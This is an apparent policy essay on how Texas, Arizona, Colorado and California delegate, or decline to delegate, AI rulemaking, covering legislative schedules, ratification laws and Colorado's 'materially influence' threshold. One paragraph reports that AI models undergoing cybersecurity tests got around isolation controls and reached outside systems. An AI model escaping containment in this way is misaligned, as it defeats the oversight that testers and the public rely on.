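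The attorney general has no power under the act to write rules, so he cannot define "intentionally aims" or decide by regulation that a new kind of system counts as social scoring. He can bring a case and argue for his reading, but a judge decides. Cities and counties cannot supply the missing detail either, because the act overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems.

### A council that cannot bind anyone

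The act also creates the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose seven members come from the public. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The council can study AI regulation, train officials and recommend changes to the legislature. It may not adopt rules or issue guidance "that is binding for any entity," and it may not override a state agency. If the council concluded that the act missed an important new kind of system, it could report that to the legislature.

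By the summer of 2026, about a year after Abbott signed the act, the council still had no members. The state's chief information officer, Tony Sauerhoff, said appointments were pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Abbott had appointed eight people to a different AI board in November 2025, but that one deals with state agencies' own systems (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025)). If the council's seats stay empty, legislators will begin their 2027 session without the advice the act was supposed to give them.

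### A sandbox that can only loosen

HB 149 gives the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, real power to act between sessions in one area, the *regulatory sandbox*. DIR runs this program, which lets a company test an AI system for a limited time without the licenses or registrations it would normally need.

Suppose a start-up wants to test an AI system that gives mental health advice, which would normally require a state license. The start-up applies to DIR and the licensing agency, describing the system, its likely effects on consumers and privacy, and its plan for limiting harm. If both agencies approve, the start-up can test for up to 36 months, and DIR can extend the test for good cause. The start-up must report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish it for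 breaking a rule the program has waived. The bans described above still apply.

DIR must also send the legislature an annual report on the sandbox, with recommended changes to the law, so legislators could learn from the tests which old rules fit AI badly. But between sessions, Texas agencies can use HB 149 only to suspend a requirement for an AI company, not to add one. The only rule the act orders an agency to write concerns the sandbox application form.

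Texas legislators were willing to delegate authority over the government's own use of AI. Under AI laws passed in the same session, DIR's board adopted a code of ethics and minimum standards for public bodies in February 2026, about eight months after the session ended (GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*). The board can amend those standards at any time through the ordinary state procedure.

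### Nineteen months between sessions

The Texas legislature's 2025 regular session ended on June 2, and the next one begins 589 days later, on January 12, 2027. By Bednar's count, the average federal rulemaking takes 292 days from proposal to finished text, just under half that time.

AI changed a great deal in the same period. The research group METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete about half the time. Its estimates rose from about two hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to more than ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, eleven months before the Texas legislature's next regular session. The second estimate has a wide margin of error, but even a much smaller rise would be large for half a year.

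At the DIR board meeting in the summer of 2026, members asked Sauerhoff about the security of the state's test environments. Companies had recently disclosed a new kind of incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models undergoing cybersecurity tests had got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached outside systems. HB 149 does not require developers to contain a model during testing, and no agency could issue such a rule under the act. The attorney general also cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

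A change to the act would take more than nineteen months to apply to companies. Legislators could begin filing bills for the new session on November 9, 2026, and filed more than 1,200 that day (Ardary, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*, 2026). An AI amendment must compete with these for attention during the 140-day session. Democrats will control the House and Republicans the Senate (Cobler, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*, 2026), so either party can block the amendment. Texas bills commonly take effect on September 1 unless large majorities vote for them to take effect immediately. A correction to HB 149 passed without such majorities would therefore bind companies from September 2027, twenty-seven months after the last session ended.

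The same obstacles protect the act. There is no agency rule, so challengers cannot argue that an agency exceeded its powers. The bill passed with large majorities from both parties, and repealing it would need both houses. But the next attorney general could stop enforcing it, and federal law could override it. When he signed the bill, Abbott noted that Congress might forbid states to enforce AI rules, and he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if that happened, according to the signed copy of the act from the Texas Legislature.

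### Suing under an older law

On October 23, 2026, without waiting for the next legislative session, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had deceived Texans about the safety of ChatGPT. He relied on the state's older laws against deceptive trade practices (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). He is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and get approval for every new model from a court-appointed evaluator.

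The second demand goes much further than HB 149, which does not require anyone to approve a model before release. The older laws probably suited Paxton better because liability under them depends on what a company told its customers, so he does not have to prove that OpenAI aimed to cause harm. He also avoids the 60-day period for fixing violations.

If Paxton wins everything he seeks in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Texas will have something like a licensing system for one company, although no legislator voted for it. Other developers could still release models without approval. The outcome also depends on who is attorney general. Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate when he sued, and Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was financing his campaign (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). His successor can narrow, settle or drop the case.

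### SB 14: Texas judges need not defer

In the same session, Texas legislators changed how courts treat state agencies' legal interpretations. Under SB 14, which Abbott signed in April 2025, a court "is not required to give deference" to an agency's reading of a law or of the agency's own rules. When a court reviews an agency's decision in a dispute with a particular person or company, it must decide all legal questions for itself. Judges may still consider an agency's view if it is reasonable and does not conflict with the statute's plain words.

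SB 14 changes less than it appears to. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 14*, written for a House committee, Texas courts never expressly adopted *Chevron*, though in some cases they did defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. A judge who finds an agency's reasoning convincing can still follow it, much as federal judges can after *Loper Bright*. Under SB 14, however, an agency can no longer win with a reading that the judge considers reasonable but not the best.

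SB 14 matters mainly for agencies that apply older statutes to AI, since HB 149 leaves agencies almost nothing to interpret. Suppose the Texas Medical Board decided that an AI system that diagnoses patients without a doctor is practicing medicine. A company could challenge that reading, and the court would decide for itself what "practicing medicine" means. If the board lost, it would have to wait for the legislature to meet, possibly for nineteen months.

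SB 14 also gives challengers more procedural grounds to attack a rule. When an agency adopts a rule, it has to prepare statements on how the rule will affect local jobs and the growth of government. Previously, the rule stood even if the agency failed to prepare them. Now a challenger can sue over the omission within two years, and the court can send the rule back for the agency to revise or readopt.

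The law also created the Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office in the governor's office, with up to 18 staff and a budget of $22.8 million over five years. The Texas Tribune's *Abbott signs first bill of session into law, creating a Texas DOGE* reports that some Democrats objected because Texas already had a commission to review its agencies, and some Republicans complained that the bill expanded government. The office is supposed to help agencies find unnecessary or ineffective rules. In principle that includes outdated AI rules, but most of its listed tasks involve cutting requirements, such as shortening forms and reducing fees.

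### Arizona: a legislature that doubted itself

Arizona's legislature meets every year, so its longest ordinary wait between sessions is much shorter than that of Texas. The 2026 session ended on June 13, and the next begins in January 2027, about seven months later. The House committee on AI heard several AI bills on February 12, 2026. Sievers (2026) reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* that some legislators still thought a part-time body could not match the speed of generative AI. Representative Alexander Kolodin, a Republican lawyer, said the legislature's schedule left it poorly placed to regulate AI.

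Kolodin's HB 2410 would have kept a person's conversation with an AI system out of court whenever the same conversation with a lawyer, doctor or priest would be privileged, and left judges to work out the details case by case. Courts sit all year, but they can act only when somebody brings a suit, and their rulings usually bind the whole state only after an appeal.

The committee also unanimously approved HB 2311, which would have required chatbot companies to tell minors that they were talking to a machine and to take reasonable steps against sexual content and emotional dependence. Google supported the bill and the legislature passed it, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it. Even if she had signed it, its duties would not have begun until October 1, 2027, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*. That is more than nineteen months after the hearing, about as long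 as the wait between Texas sessions.

A legislature that cannot keep pace could hand the details to an agency that works all year. HB 2592, introduced by Representative Wilmeth, did nearly the opposite. Under the version that the House passed in February, Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2592* (2026), a state agency could adopt a rule "specifically regulating" AI systems or computational resources only if it met four conditions:

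- The legislature had expressly delegated power to address a specific harm.
- The rule was the least restrictive way to achieve the statute's purpose.
- Its benefits clearly outweighed its effects on innovation and competition.
- It created no barrier to market entry and no advantage for existing firms.

The first condition roughly matches what federal courts now look for when an agency claims a large power. The fourth would be very hard to meet, because almost any duty, even a short annual report, burdens a newcomer more than a large company that already employs lawyers. A challenger could have used this condition against nearly every AI rule. The bill also defined a computational resource as any tool or system that helps people compute, store or transmit information, which seems to include an ordinary telephone.

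The House version also contained a ratification clause that covered only emergency or temporary rules. If such a rule was in force when a session began, both houses had to schedule a vote on it within 30 days, and the rule would lapse at the end of the session unless a majority in each house had approved it. So an agency could have acted in July against a dangerous new product, and legislators would have decided in January or February whether to keep the rule.

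The Senate deleted this clause, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*, but left the four conditions in place. It passed the amended bill 16–11 in April, and the House agreed 32–23 on June 9. Hobbs vetoed the bill on June 19, writing that it repeated work the state was already doing and would hinder the efficient and responsible adoption of AI.

Her veto is poor evidence about ratification, because the bill no longer contained the ratification clause. It was also one of many. News From The States' *Katie Hobbs adds 88 vetoes to her record* (2026) reports that Hobbs, a Democrat facing a Republican legislature, vetoed 88 bills that day, bringing her total for the year to 151. The four conditions could easily return in a later session, since both chambers have now voted for them.

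### Deference and ratification in other states

Texas was one of five states that limited judicial deference by statute in 2025, along with Kentucky, Louisiana, Missouri and Oklahoma, according to Ballotpedia's *Administrative State 2025 Legislation Report*, which covers the year up to August. Legislators in 21 states considered such bills, more than twice the activity of the year before. These numbers leave out states that had already acted. Arizona told its courts to stop deferring in 2018, and Florida's voters put the same instruction into their constitution that year.

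In 2025, five states also passed ratification laws, which require legislators to approve rules above a certain cost. That threshold varies by state. People often call these REINS laws, after a proposed federal act that would require Congress to approve major rules. The House of Representatives has passed the proposal several times, but it has never become law. In 2025 the House removed a version of it from the large tax and spending bill before voting.

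| State | Rules that need approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | New rules, with some exceptions below $500,000 over two years | Legislature |
| Louisiana | Rules costing $200,000 a year or $600,000 over three years | Legislative committee, or the governor if the committee does not act for 30 days |
| North Carolina | Rules with an effect of $20 million or more within five years | Legislature |
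| Oklahoma | All rules | Legislature |
| Utah | Rules costing $2 million or more over five years | Legislature |

The count of five covers only one year, and Florida and Wisconsin already had laws of this kind. States also did not all move in the same direction. Ballotpedia counted 144 new laws and resolutions in 2025 that reduced agencies' power and 128 that increased it.

An AI rule could easily reach the lower thresholds. Suppose Utah required bias tests for hiring software, and 200 companies each spent $2,000 a year on them. The rule would cost $400,000 a year, or $2 million over five years, so it would need a vote of the legislature. If the agency later doubled the size of the test, the extra cost could reach the threshold again. In North Carolina, the same rule would fall far below the threshold.

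The vote adds delay when an agency finishes a rule while the legislature is out of session. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days each winter, so an agency that finished its rule in April might have to wait nine months for the next one, after a rulemaking that had already taken about a year. None of the five states has a biennial legislature, but in a state that did, a rule finished just after the session could wait close to two years.

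Louisiana partly avoids this problem because its approval comes from a committee that can meet when the full legislature is away, and because the governor can step in after 30 days. But committee approval raises a constitutional question. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house of Congress could not veto an agency's decision by itself, and some state courts have rejected similar arrangements under their own constitutions. A full vote followed by the governor's signature is slower but legally much safer.

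### The democratic case for ratification

The argument for ratification is serious. A costly rule can affect people as much as a statute, but the officials who write it are not elected. Legislators can pass a vague law that nobody opposes, leave the painful choices to an agency and then blame the agency for them. A required vote makes legislators take a public position on those choices. This seems especially attractive for AI, where the choices involve free speech, jobs and privacy, and technical experts have no special right to settle them.

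Ratification can also make a rule more durable. If both houses and the governor approve a rule by statute, challengers can hardly claim that the agency lacked authority for it. An AI rule ratified this way would be much safer from that challenge than one based on an agency's reading of an old law.

Legislators can already repeal any rule by passing a bill. Under most ratification laws, a rule also fails if they do nothing, so a committee chair can defeat it by never scheduling a vote. This undermines the accountability that supporters promise, because no one has to take a position. Colorado creates a similar risk, since new rules there expire unless the legislature extends them.

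Legislators also have little time to study a technical rule. *Hobbs signs final batch of bills for the 2026 session* (Sievers, 2026) reports that Arizona's legislature sent the governor more than 200 bills in the session's last week. An update to a bias test would have received very little attention that week, and members who said in February that they could not keep pace with AI would have had to judge it. The thresholds also measure a rule's cost and not its benefits, so a rule that prevents great harm at moderate expense needs a vote, while a cheap rule that accomplishes nothing does not.

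Nobody yet knows how much harm or good the new laws do. Ballotpedia has counted the states that passed them, but not the rules that have since lapsed without a vote or those that agencies never proposed because they expected to lose.

The clause that Arizona's Senate deleted addressed the main objection better than most of the laws that passed. A rule would have taken effect first, legislators would have had to schedule a vote on it within 30 days, and a simple majority would have been enough to ratify it. But this works only if the legislature returns before the rule expires. In Texas, an emergency rule lasts at most 180 days, including its one extension. A rule adopted the day after the 2025 session ended would have lapsed by early December of that year, thirteen months before the next regular session, when legislators could ratify it. For this to work in a state with biennial sessions,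 temporary AI rules would have to last until the legislature next meets.

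## Colorado: a law rewritten before it took effect

Colorado has twice given its attorney general the power to write AI rules for companies, a power Texas gave to no agency. The state never enforced the first law, a sweeping one from 2024. The second is narrower and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also lets the attorney general clarify the phrase that determines which AI systems it covers. In August 2026 his office proposed two versions of that clarification, and by October it had chosen the one that covers fewer decisions.

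### From a duty of care to a duty to explain

Governor Jared Polis signed the original law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as systems that made an important decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in making it. Companies that built or used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also required risk-management programs and impact assessments. It allowed Attorney General Phil Weiser to write rules but set no deadline, and two years later he had not adopted any.

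According to the law firm Davis Polk, AI companies and eventually the White House objected that these duties were too broad. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then asked a group of business, technology and consumer representatives to consider changes, and in March 2026 they proposed a replacement.

In April, before the legislature had passed the rewrite, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated free speech. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. A Justice Department official claimed that the law threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological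 bias," according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain unfavorable results and offer a way to contest them. In two years, Colorado legislators had passed the law, postponed it and then narrowed it. A legislature that meets every year can evidently move quickly on AI, but the duty of care that companies had prepared for never took effect.

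### What the act settles and what it leaves open

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets most of the framework in the statute itself. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Before software influences such a decision, the company using it must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision, explain the software's part in it and tell the person how to learn more. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable."

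Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, an attorney general who thinks a company can fix a violation must usually give it 60 days to do so before suing.

The act requires the attorney general to adopt two sets of rules by January 1, 2027, one on the explanations that follow an unfavorable decision and the other on the rights to correction and human review. It also permits, but does not require, him to clarify how the definition of "materially influence" applies, using "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators." That definition largely determines the act's scope, because the duties apply only to software that materially influences a decision.

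The statutory definition requires the software's output to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses." Weiser could have met his deadline without adding to this definition, but employers would then have had to guess which uses counted as trivial.

Because of a small defect, the act, read literally, gave Weiser no specific power to clarify "materially influence" during 2026. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it lists several clauses that took effect when Polis signed it, so that rulemaking could begin. The list includes both mandatory rulemaking powers but omits the subsection on "materially influence." It has the next subsection instead, about adding parties to lawsuits, which looks like a numbering mistake.

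The attorney general's department also cites other powers, including a general power under consumer protection law and the power in the 2024 law, which remains in force until January 1. A challenger could answer that the 2024 law never used the phrase. Weiser's office could remove the doubt by adopting that part of the rules again in January. The objection may never reach a court, since NetChoice, a technology trade group that often sues over state laws, has described the power as "expressly granted."

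### Two thresholds for one phrase

The department published its draft on August 11, less than three months after the act became law. The legislature had given the department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of an additional employee.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of "materially influence" and asked the public which to adopt. Both presume that software materially influences a decision if it produces a score, rank, recommendation or similar output about the person, if the decision-maker sees that output or the software uses it to screen what she sees, and if the decision is consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the output was a de minimis factor. The two definitions differ on what counts as de minimis.

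Under the low threshold, which the department called Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. A company could rebut the presumption by proving that the decision-maker recorded her own judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it.

Under the high threshold, Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor." It may also be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that a person with the necessary knowledge and authority analyzed substantial other information that supported the decision.

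Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job. Its software scores and ranks the applicants, and a manager opens only the top 20 applications. She sees the scores, reads the résumés, grades a work sample from each applicant, and is free to choose any of them.

The software ranked one applicant 150th, so the manager never saw his application. The ranking decided his case, so the company cannot rebut the presumption under either threshold. Another applicant ranked 15th, and the manager rejected her mainly because her work sample was poor. The presumption applies because the manager saw the low rank and the rejection was consistent with it. The company would probably lose under the low threshold, since a score that the manager read first is hard to dismiss as trivial, but it would probably win under the high threshold, because the work sample mattered much more.

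| What happened to the applicant | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 150th, and the manager never opened the application | Covered | Covered |
| Ranked 15th, and the manager saw the score first but relied mainly on the work sample | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Ranked 15th, and the manager recorded her judgment before she saw the score | Not covered | Probably not covered |

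The choice of threshold matters a lot to the applicant who came 15th. Under the low threshold, she would get an explanation within 30 days and could ask the company to correct its data and reconsider. Under the high threshold, the company would owe her only the general notice, which it must give anyway because the same software excluded other people. California's rules would also leave her out, because they cover only decisions made without qualified human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

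The high threshold gives companies a reason to have a competent person read the evidence, which has some value. But it mostly measures what the reviewer did, and the score may still have influenced her. A manager who has just seen a score of 41 may unknowingly grade the work sample less generously, and the company can't easily find out.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect coverage if a tool ranks or scores people, whichever standard the department adopted. That advice is right about the tool but not about every decision made with it. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, noted that the high threshold would make it easier for companies with today's workflows to argue that they fall outside the act.

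### The October draft

SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department to adopt the high threshold and strengthen it. It also asked that the rules state that automated sorting for human review does not materially influence a decision. If read broadly, that provision could exempt the software that ranked our first applicant 150th, although the statute counts "constraining" a decision as a way to affect it.

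The department released a revised draft on October 6, after planning to do so by September 23. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. He says the new draft adopted the high threshold but kept the presumption. He welcomed the threshold and argued that other parts of the draft exceeded the statute. At the October 26 hearing, business groups also asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

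Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. Colorado rules normally take effect no sooner than 20 days after publication, so rules published after mid-December could not be in force on January 1. The act takes effect that day regardless of the rulemaking, although Davis Polk describes its start date as conditional on it. If the rules are late, companies must still comply with the statute itself.

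### Does the draft exceed the statute?

Crenshaw mainly objects to the presumption. He argues that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, but the presumption applies whenever the two agree. An accurate tool and a careful manager will often agree, so he says the rule penalizes accuracy. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the legislature expressly authorized "presumptions," which infer one fact from another that is easier to prove. The company can still rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

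The August version of the high threshold had a related weakness. The only way it listed to rebut the presumption was to show that the output was de minimis. It gave companies no separate way to rebut the presumption by proving that the output had not changed the result, even though the statute makes changing the result a separate requirement. Adding one sentence would fix this.

Crenshaw's objection about data sources is partly right. The act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and the draft requires them to identify each source by name. He argues that listing categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. But a data broker's name does not tell an applicant whether it supplied her credit history or her old addresses, so both the names and the categories are useful. He has a better case against a clause that, by his account,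 presumes a company knows where its vendors got their data. The act requires this disclosure only "to the extent" that the developer gives the company the necessary information.

He understates the statute's requirements for human review. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision, as he says, but must also consider the relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not "default to the system output."

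The requirement to give reasons seems to me more open to challenge than any of these provisions. According to Davis Polk, the 2024 law made companies state the principal reasons for an unfavorable decision, and the 2026 act dropped that requirement. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would restore it, making companies give the principal reasons "with specificity" and disclose the person's score if it was one of them. The department can argue that nobody can describe the software's role without mentioning the reasons. But the legislature had the old wording in front of it and removed it, and a court may take that seriously. Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act makes a rule void if it conflicts with a statute, and a rule is not lawful merely because no statute forbids it.

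### Is the draft too weak?

Kara Williams, a lawyer for the privacy group EPIC, testified on October 26 that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility." EPIC also filed joint written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

The statute supports the critics on the threshold. "De minimis" ordinarily means trifling, and the act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses," which also suggests a low threshold. The 2024 law used a higher test, "substantial factor," and the legislature replaced those words. The high threshold restores that test by defining a de minimis factor as one that is not a substantial factor. The department could answer that the 2026 act narrowed the law overall and gave it discretion to clarify the phrase, but the power to clarify a term does not obviously include the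 power to replace it with the term the legislature dropped.

Few people are in a position to bring that challenge. Businesses prefer the high threshold, and a rejected applicant excluded by that threshold won't receive the letter telling her that a score counted against her. An advocacy group would have to show that the rule harms it or its members.

The attorney general can't repair the act's other weaknesses. Companies do not have to test their software for bias. Individuals cannot sue under the act and can get human review only where it is commercially reasonable. The act leaves Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws in force, so a rejected applicant can still sue under them.

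### A court order that waits for the rules

On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge approved an arrangement between xAI and the state that ties enforcement of the law to the rulemaking. The order (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. The injunction would block the law while xAI's lawsuit continues. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the state may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

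If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI's motion will be due by January 28, 2027. The judge must then read both sides' arguments, so the state may be unable to enforce anything until spring or later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies also won't be penalized for anything they do before the pause ends.

Lawyers disagree about whom the order protects. Proskauer and Bloomberg Government describe a pause for the whole law, while Jenner & Block describes a promise not to enforce it against xAI. The timetable expressly includes a replacement law, so the pause presumably also covers the 2026 act. Because the order may protect only xAI, any other company that ignores the act in January is taking a risk.

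The arrangement lets the judge examine finished rules instead of guessing how the state will read the statute, but it also means that the rulemaking calendar determines when anyone can enforce a law the legislature set to take effect on January 1. xAI may have a weaker case by then. The new act excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. xAI could probably keep its chatbot Grok outside most of the act with a paragraph in its terms of use, and it would then struggle to show that the act harms it.

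### Rules that expire unless the legislature extends them

The legislature will also review the rules. Under Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act, a rule that an agency adopts between November 1 and the following October 31 expires on the May 15 after that period ends, unless the legislature passes a bill to postpone the expiry. Rules adopted in December 2026 would expire on May 15, 2028, unless legislators extend them in that year's session.

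Legislative lawyers check whether each new rule fits the statute that authorizes it, and a committee of legislators considers the ones they question. The legislature then passes a single bill that postpones the expiry of all the year's rules except those it names. A committee chair who dislikes a rule cannot easily defeat it by doing nothing, because opponents have to persuade colleagues to name it in the bill.

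Colorado's process differs from the ratification laws in Utah and North Carolina in two ways that matter for AI. The rule binds people before legislators decide whether to keep it, in this case for more than 16 months, and the review is mainly about legal authority, not cost. The Chamber and EPIC could both bring their arguments about the statute to the committee without suing. If legislators let the rule on "materially influence" lapse, the statutory definition would remain, and the attorney general could write a new rule.

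Each amendment to a rule gets its own expiry date, so an attorney general who updated the AI rules every year would need the legislature's cooperation every year, though each update could take effect first. A 2026 act also requires the department to review its rules regularly, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report*.

### What the delegation gained and cost

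The delegation sped up rulemaking. The department had 143 days from publishing its draft to the January deadline, about half the average time Bednar found for federal rules. It changed its approach to the act's central term within eight weeks, after the public had seen two written alternatives, and the statute didn't have to be amended. The 2024 law, which gave the same office general rulemaking power but no deadline, had produced no rules in two years.

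This left companies unsure of their duties. In early December an employer still could not be sure whether it would have to send a letter in January to the applicant ranked 15th. Crenshaw asked that duties under the rules begin at least 12 months after publication. The attorney general could perhaps delay the requirements that his own rules add, but he has no evident power to postpone duties that begin on January 1 under the statute itself. The department offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. That promise is not binding, and term limits require Weiser to leave office in January, days after the act takes effect. His successor could rewrite the threshold, or enforce the act more strictly as soon as the court allows enforcement.

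Legislators could have avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing between "more than trivial" and "substantial" themselves, in a few words. Employers would then have known the threshold in May. The threshold sets how much influence software must have before a rejected applicant deserves an explanation. That is a policy question whose answer does not change when the software improves, so it is poorly suited to delegation.

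The examples and indicators are a better use of the power. Hiring software increasingly writes a paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a score. The act excludes tools used "solely" to summarize information, and the attorney general cannot remove that exclusion. But the August draft treats any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an output that can trigger the presumption. A summary that calls an applicant "unmotivated" might therefore bring the tool within the act, while one that lists her previous jobs would not. The department could add those two summaries to its examples through ordinary rulemaking, and add others when employers let AI agents conduct interviews.

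## California's privacy agency: six years to a working rule

Companies must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) starting January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's act takes effect. Colorado's legislators wrote most of their law themselves and let the attorney general clarify the phrase "materially influence." California's voters gave the whole subject to a new agency, whose rules will first bind companies more than six years after the vote.

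### Delegation by ballot measure

On November 3, 2020, Californians approved Proposition 24, which rewrote the state's 2018 consumer privacy act. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now calls itself CalPrivacy, and required the agency to write regulations on people's rights to learn about a business's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and to opt out of it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the statute does not define ADMT, so the agency had to decide which software and which decisions the rights would cover.

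The California legislature would probably have to go back to the voters to take away the power Proposition 24 gave the privacy agency. Legislators cannot amend or repeal a voter-approved statute on their own unless the measure lets them, and Proposition 24 allows amendments by an ordinary majority only if they further its purposes.

Elected officials still have influence over the agency through its five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the Senate's rules committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. All of them can remove their own appointees at any time.

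### Where the six years went

| Stage | Dates | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agency and writing a first draft | November 3, 2020 to November 27, 2023 | 37 months | Staffing, and other rules that came first |
| Redrafting before formal notice | To November 22, 2024 | 12 months | Disagreement over scope, and a legal limit on the next stage |
| Formal rulemaking | To July 24, 2025 | 8 months | Compulsory comment periods, and political pressure to narrow the draft |
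| Legal review and approval | To September 22, 2025 | 2 months | Law |
| Time for companies to prepare | To January 1, 2027 | 15 months | The board's choice |

Proposition 24 set a deadline of July 1, 2022 for a long list of rules, but the agency had no staff when voters approved the measure. Its board first met in mid-2021 and hired a director that autumn. The agency then wrote the rules on ordinary privacy requests before those on ADMT, though the law didn't require that order. The rules on privacy requests took effect on March 29, 2023, nine months after the deadline.

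The first ADMT draft appeared in November 2023 for the board to discuss. According to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the agency revised it early in 2024 and held three public sessions that May. The board voted in November 2024 to begin formal rulemaking.

After the formal notice, the agency extended the comment period to February 19, 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. On April 4 the board told staff to reduce the draft's scope, according to IAPP, and on May 9 the agency published a much narrower text. It received 575 pages from 70 commenters in a second comment period but made no further substantive changes. The board adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24.

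The formal stage took 244 days, somewhat less than Bednar's average for federal rules. The required comment periods and legal review took only about three and a half months of the six years.

### The lawsuit over the earlier rules

In 2023, the California Chamber of Commerce sued over the missed deadline. Proposition 24 had called for rules by July 2022 and enforcement from July 2023, so the Chamber argued that businesses had a right to a year between the two. It asked the court to block enforcement until a year after the agency finished every required rule, including those on ADMT.

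On June 30, 2023, a Sacramento judge granted part of this request. He postponed enforcement of the March 2023 rules until March 29, 2024, and held that each later set would also have to wait a year. A state appeals court overturned his decision on February 9, 2024 because the measure did not clearly promise businesses such a delay.

The agency could then enforce its rules immediately, seven weeks before the postponement would have ended. The Chamber lost the case but delayed enforcement of the rules for more than seven months, though the statute itself remained enforceable. The board later gave companies 15 months to prepare for the ADMT rules, more than the year the Chamber had sued for.

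### Six standards and a one-year limit

The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews California regulations before they take effect, applies six standards:

- Necessity: substantial evidence in the agency's record shows a need for the rule.
- Authority: a law permits or requires the agency to adopt it.
- Reference: the agency identifies the particular law that the rule carries out.
- Consistency: the rule does not conflict with existing law.
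- Clarity: the people it affects can easily understand it.
- Nonduplication: the rule does not repeat existing law without good reason.

The office can also reject a rule for procedural mistakes, such as failing to answer comments, but it may not substitute its own policy for the agency's. After a rejection, the agency has 120 days to fix and resubmit the rule, or it can ask the governor to overrule the office.

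The standards sometimes conflict. Two sections of the privacy rules restate parts of the statute, which the nonduplication standard would normally discourage. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* defends the repetition as necessary for clarity. The broad first definition of ADMT might have had more trouble meeting the clarity standard, since a company could reasonably have wondered whether an ordinary spreadsheet "facilitates" a decision.

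California also gives agencies one year from the formal notice to finish a rule and send it to the Office of Administrative Law. An agency that misses this deadline must publish a new notice and start again. The CPPA's deadline was November 22, 2025, and it adopted its rules four months earlier.

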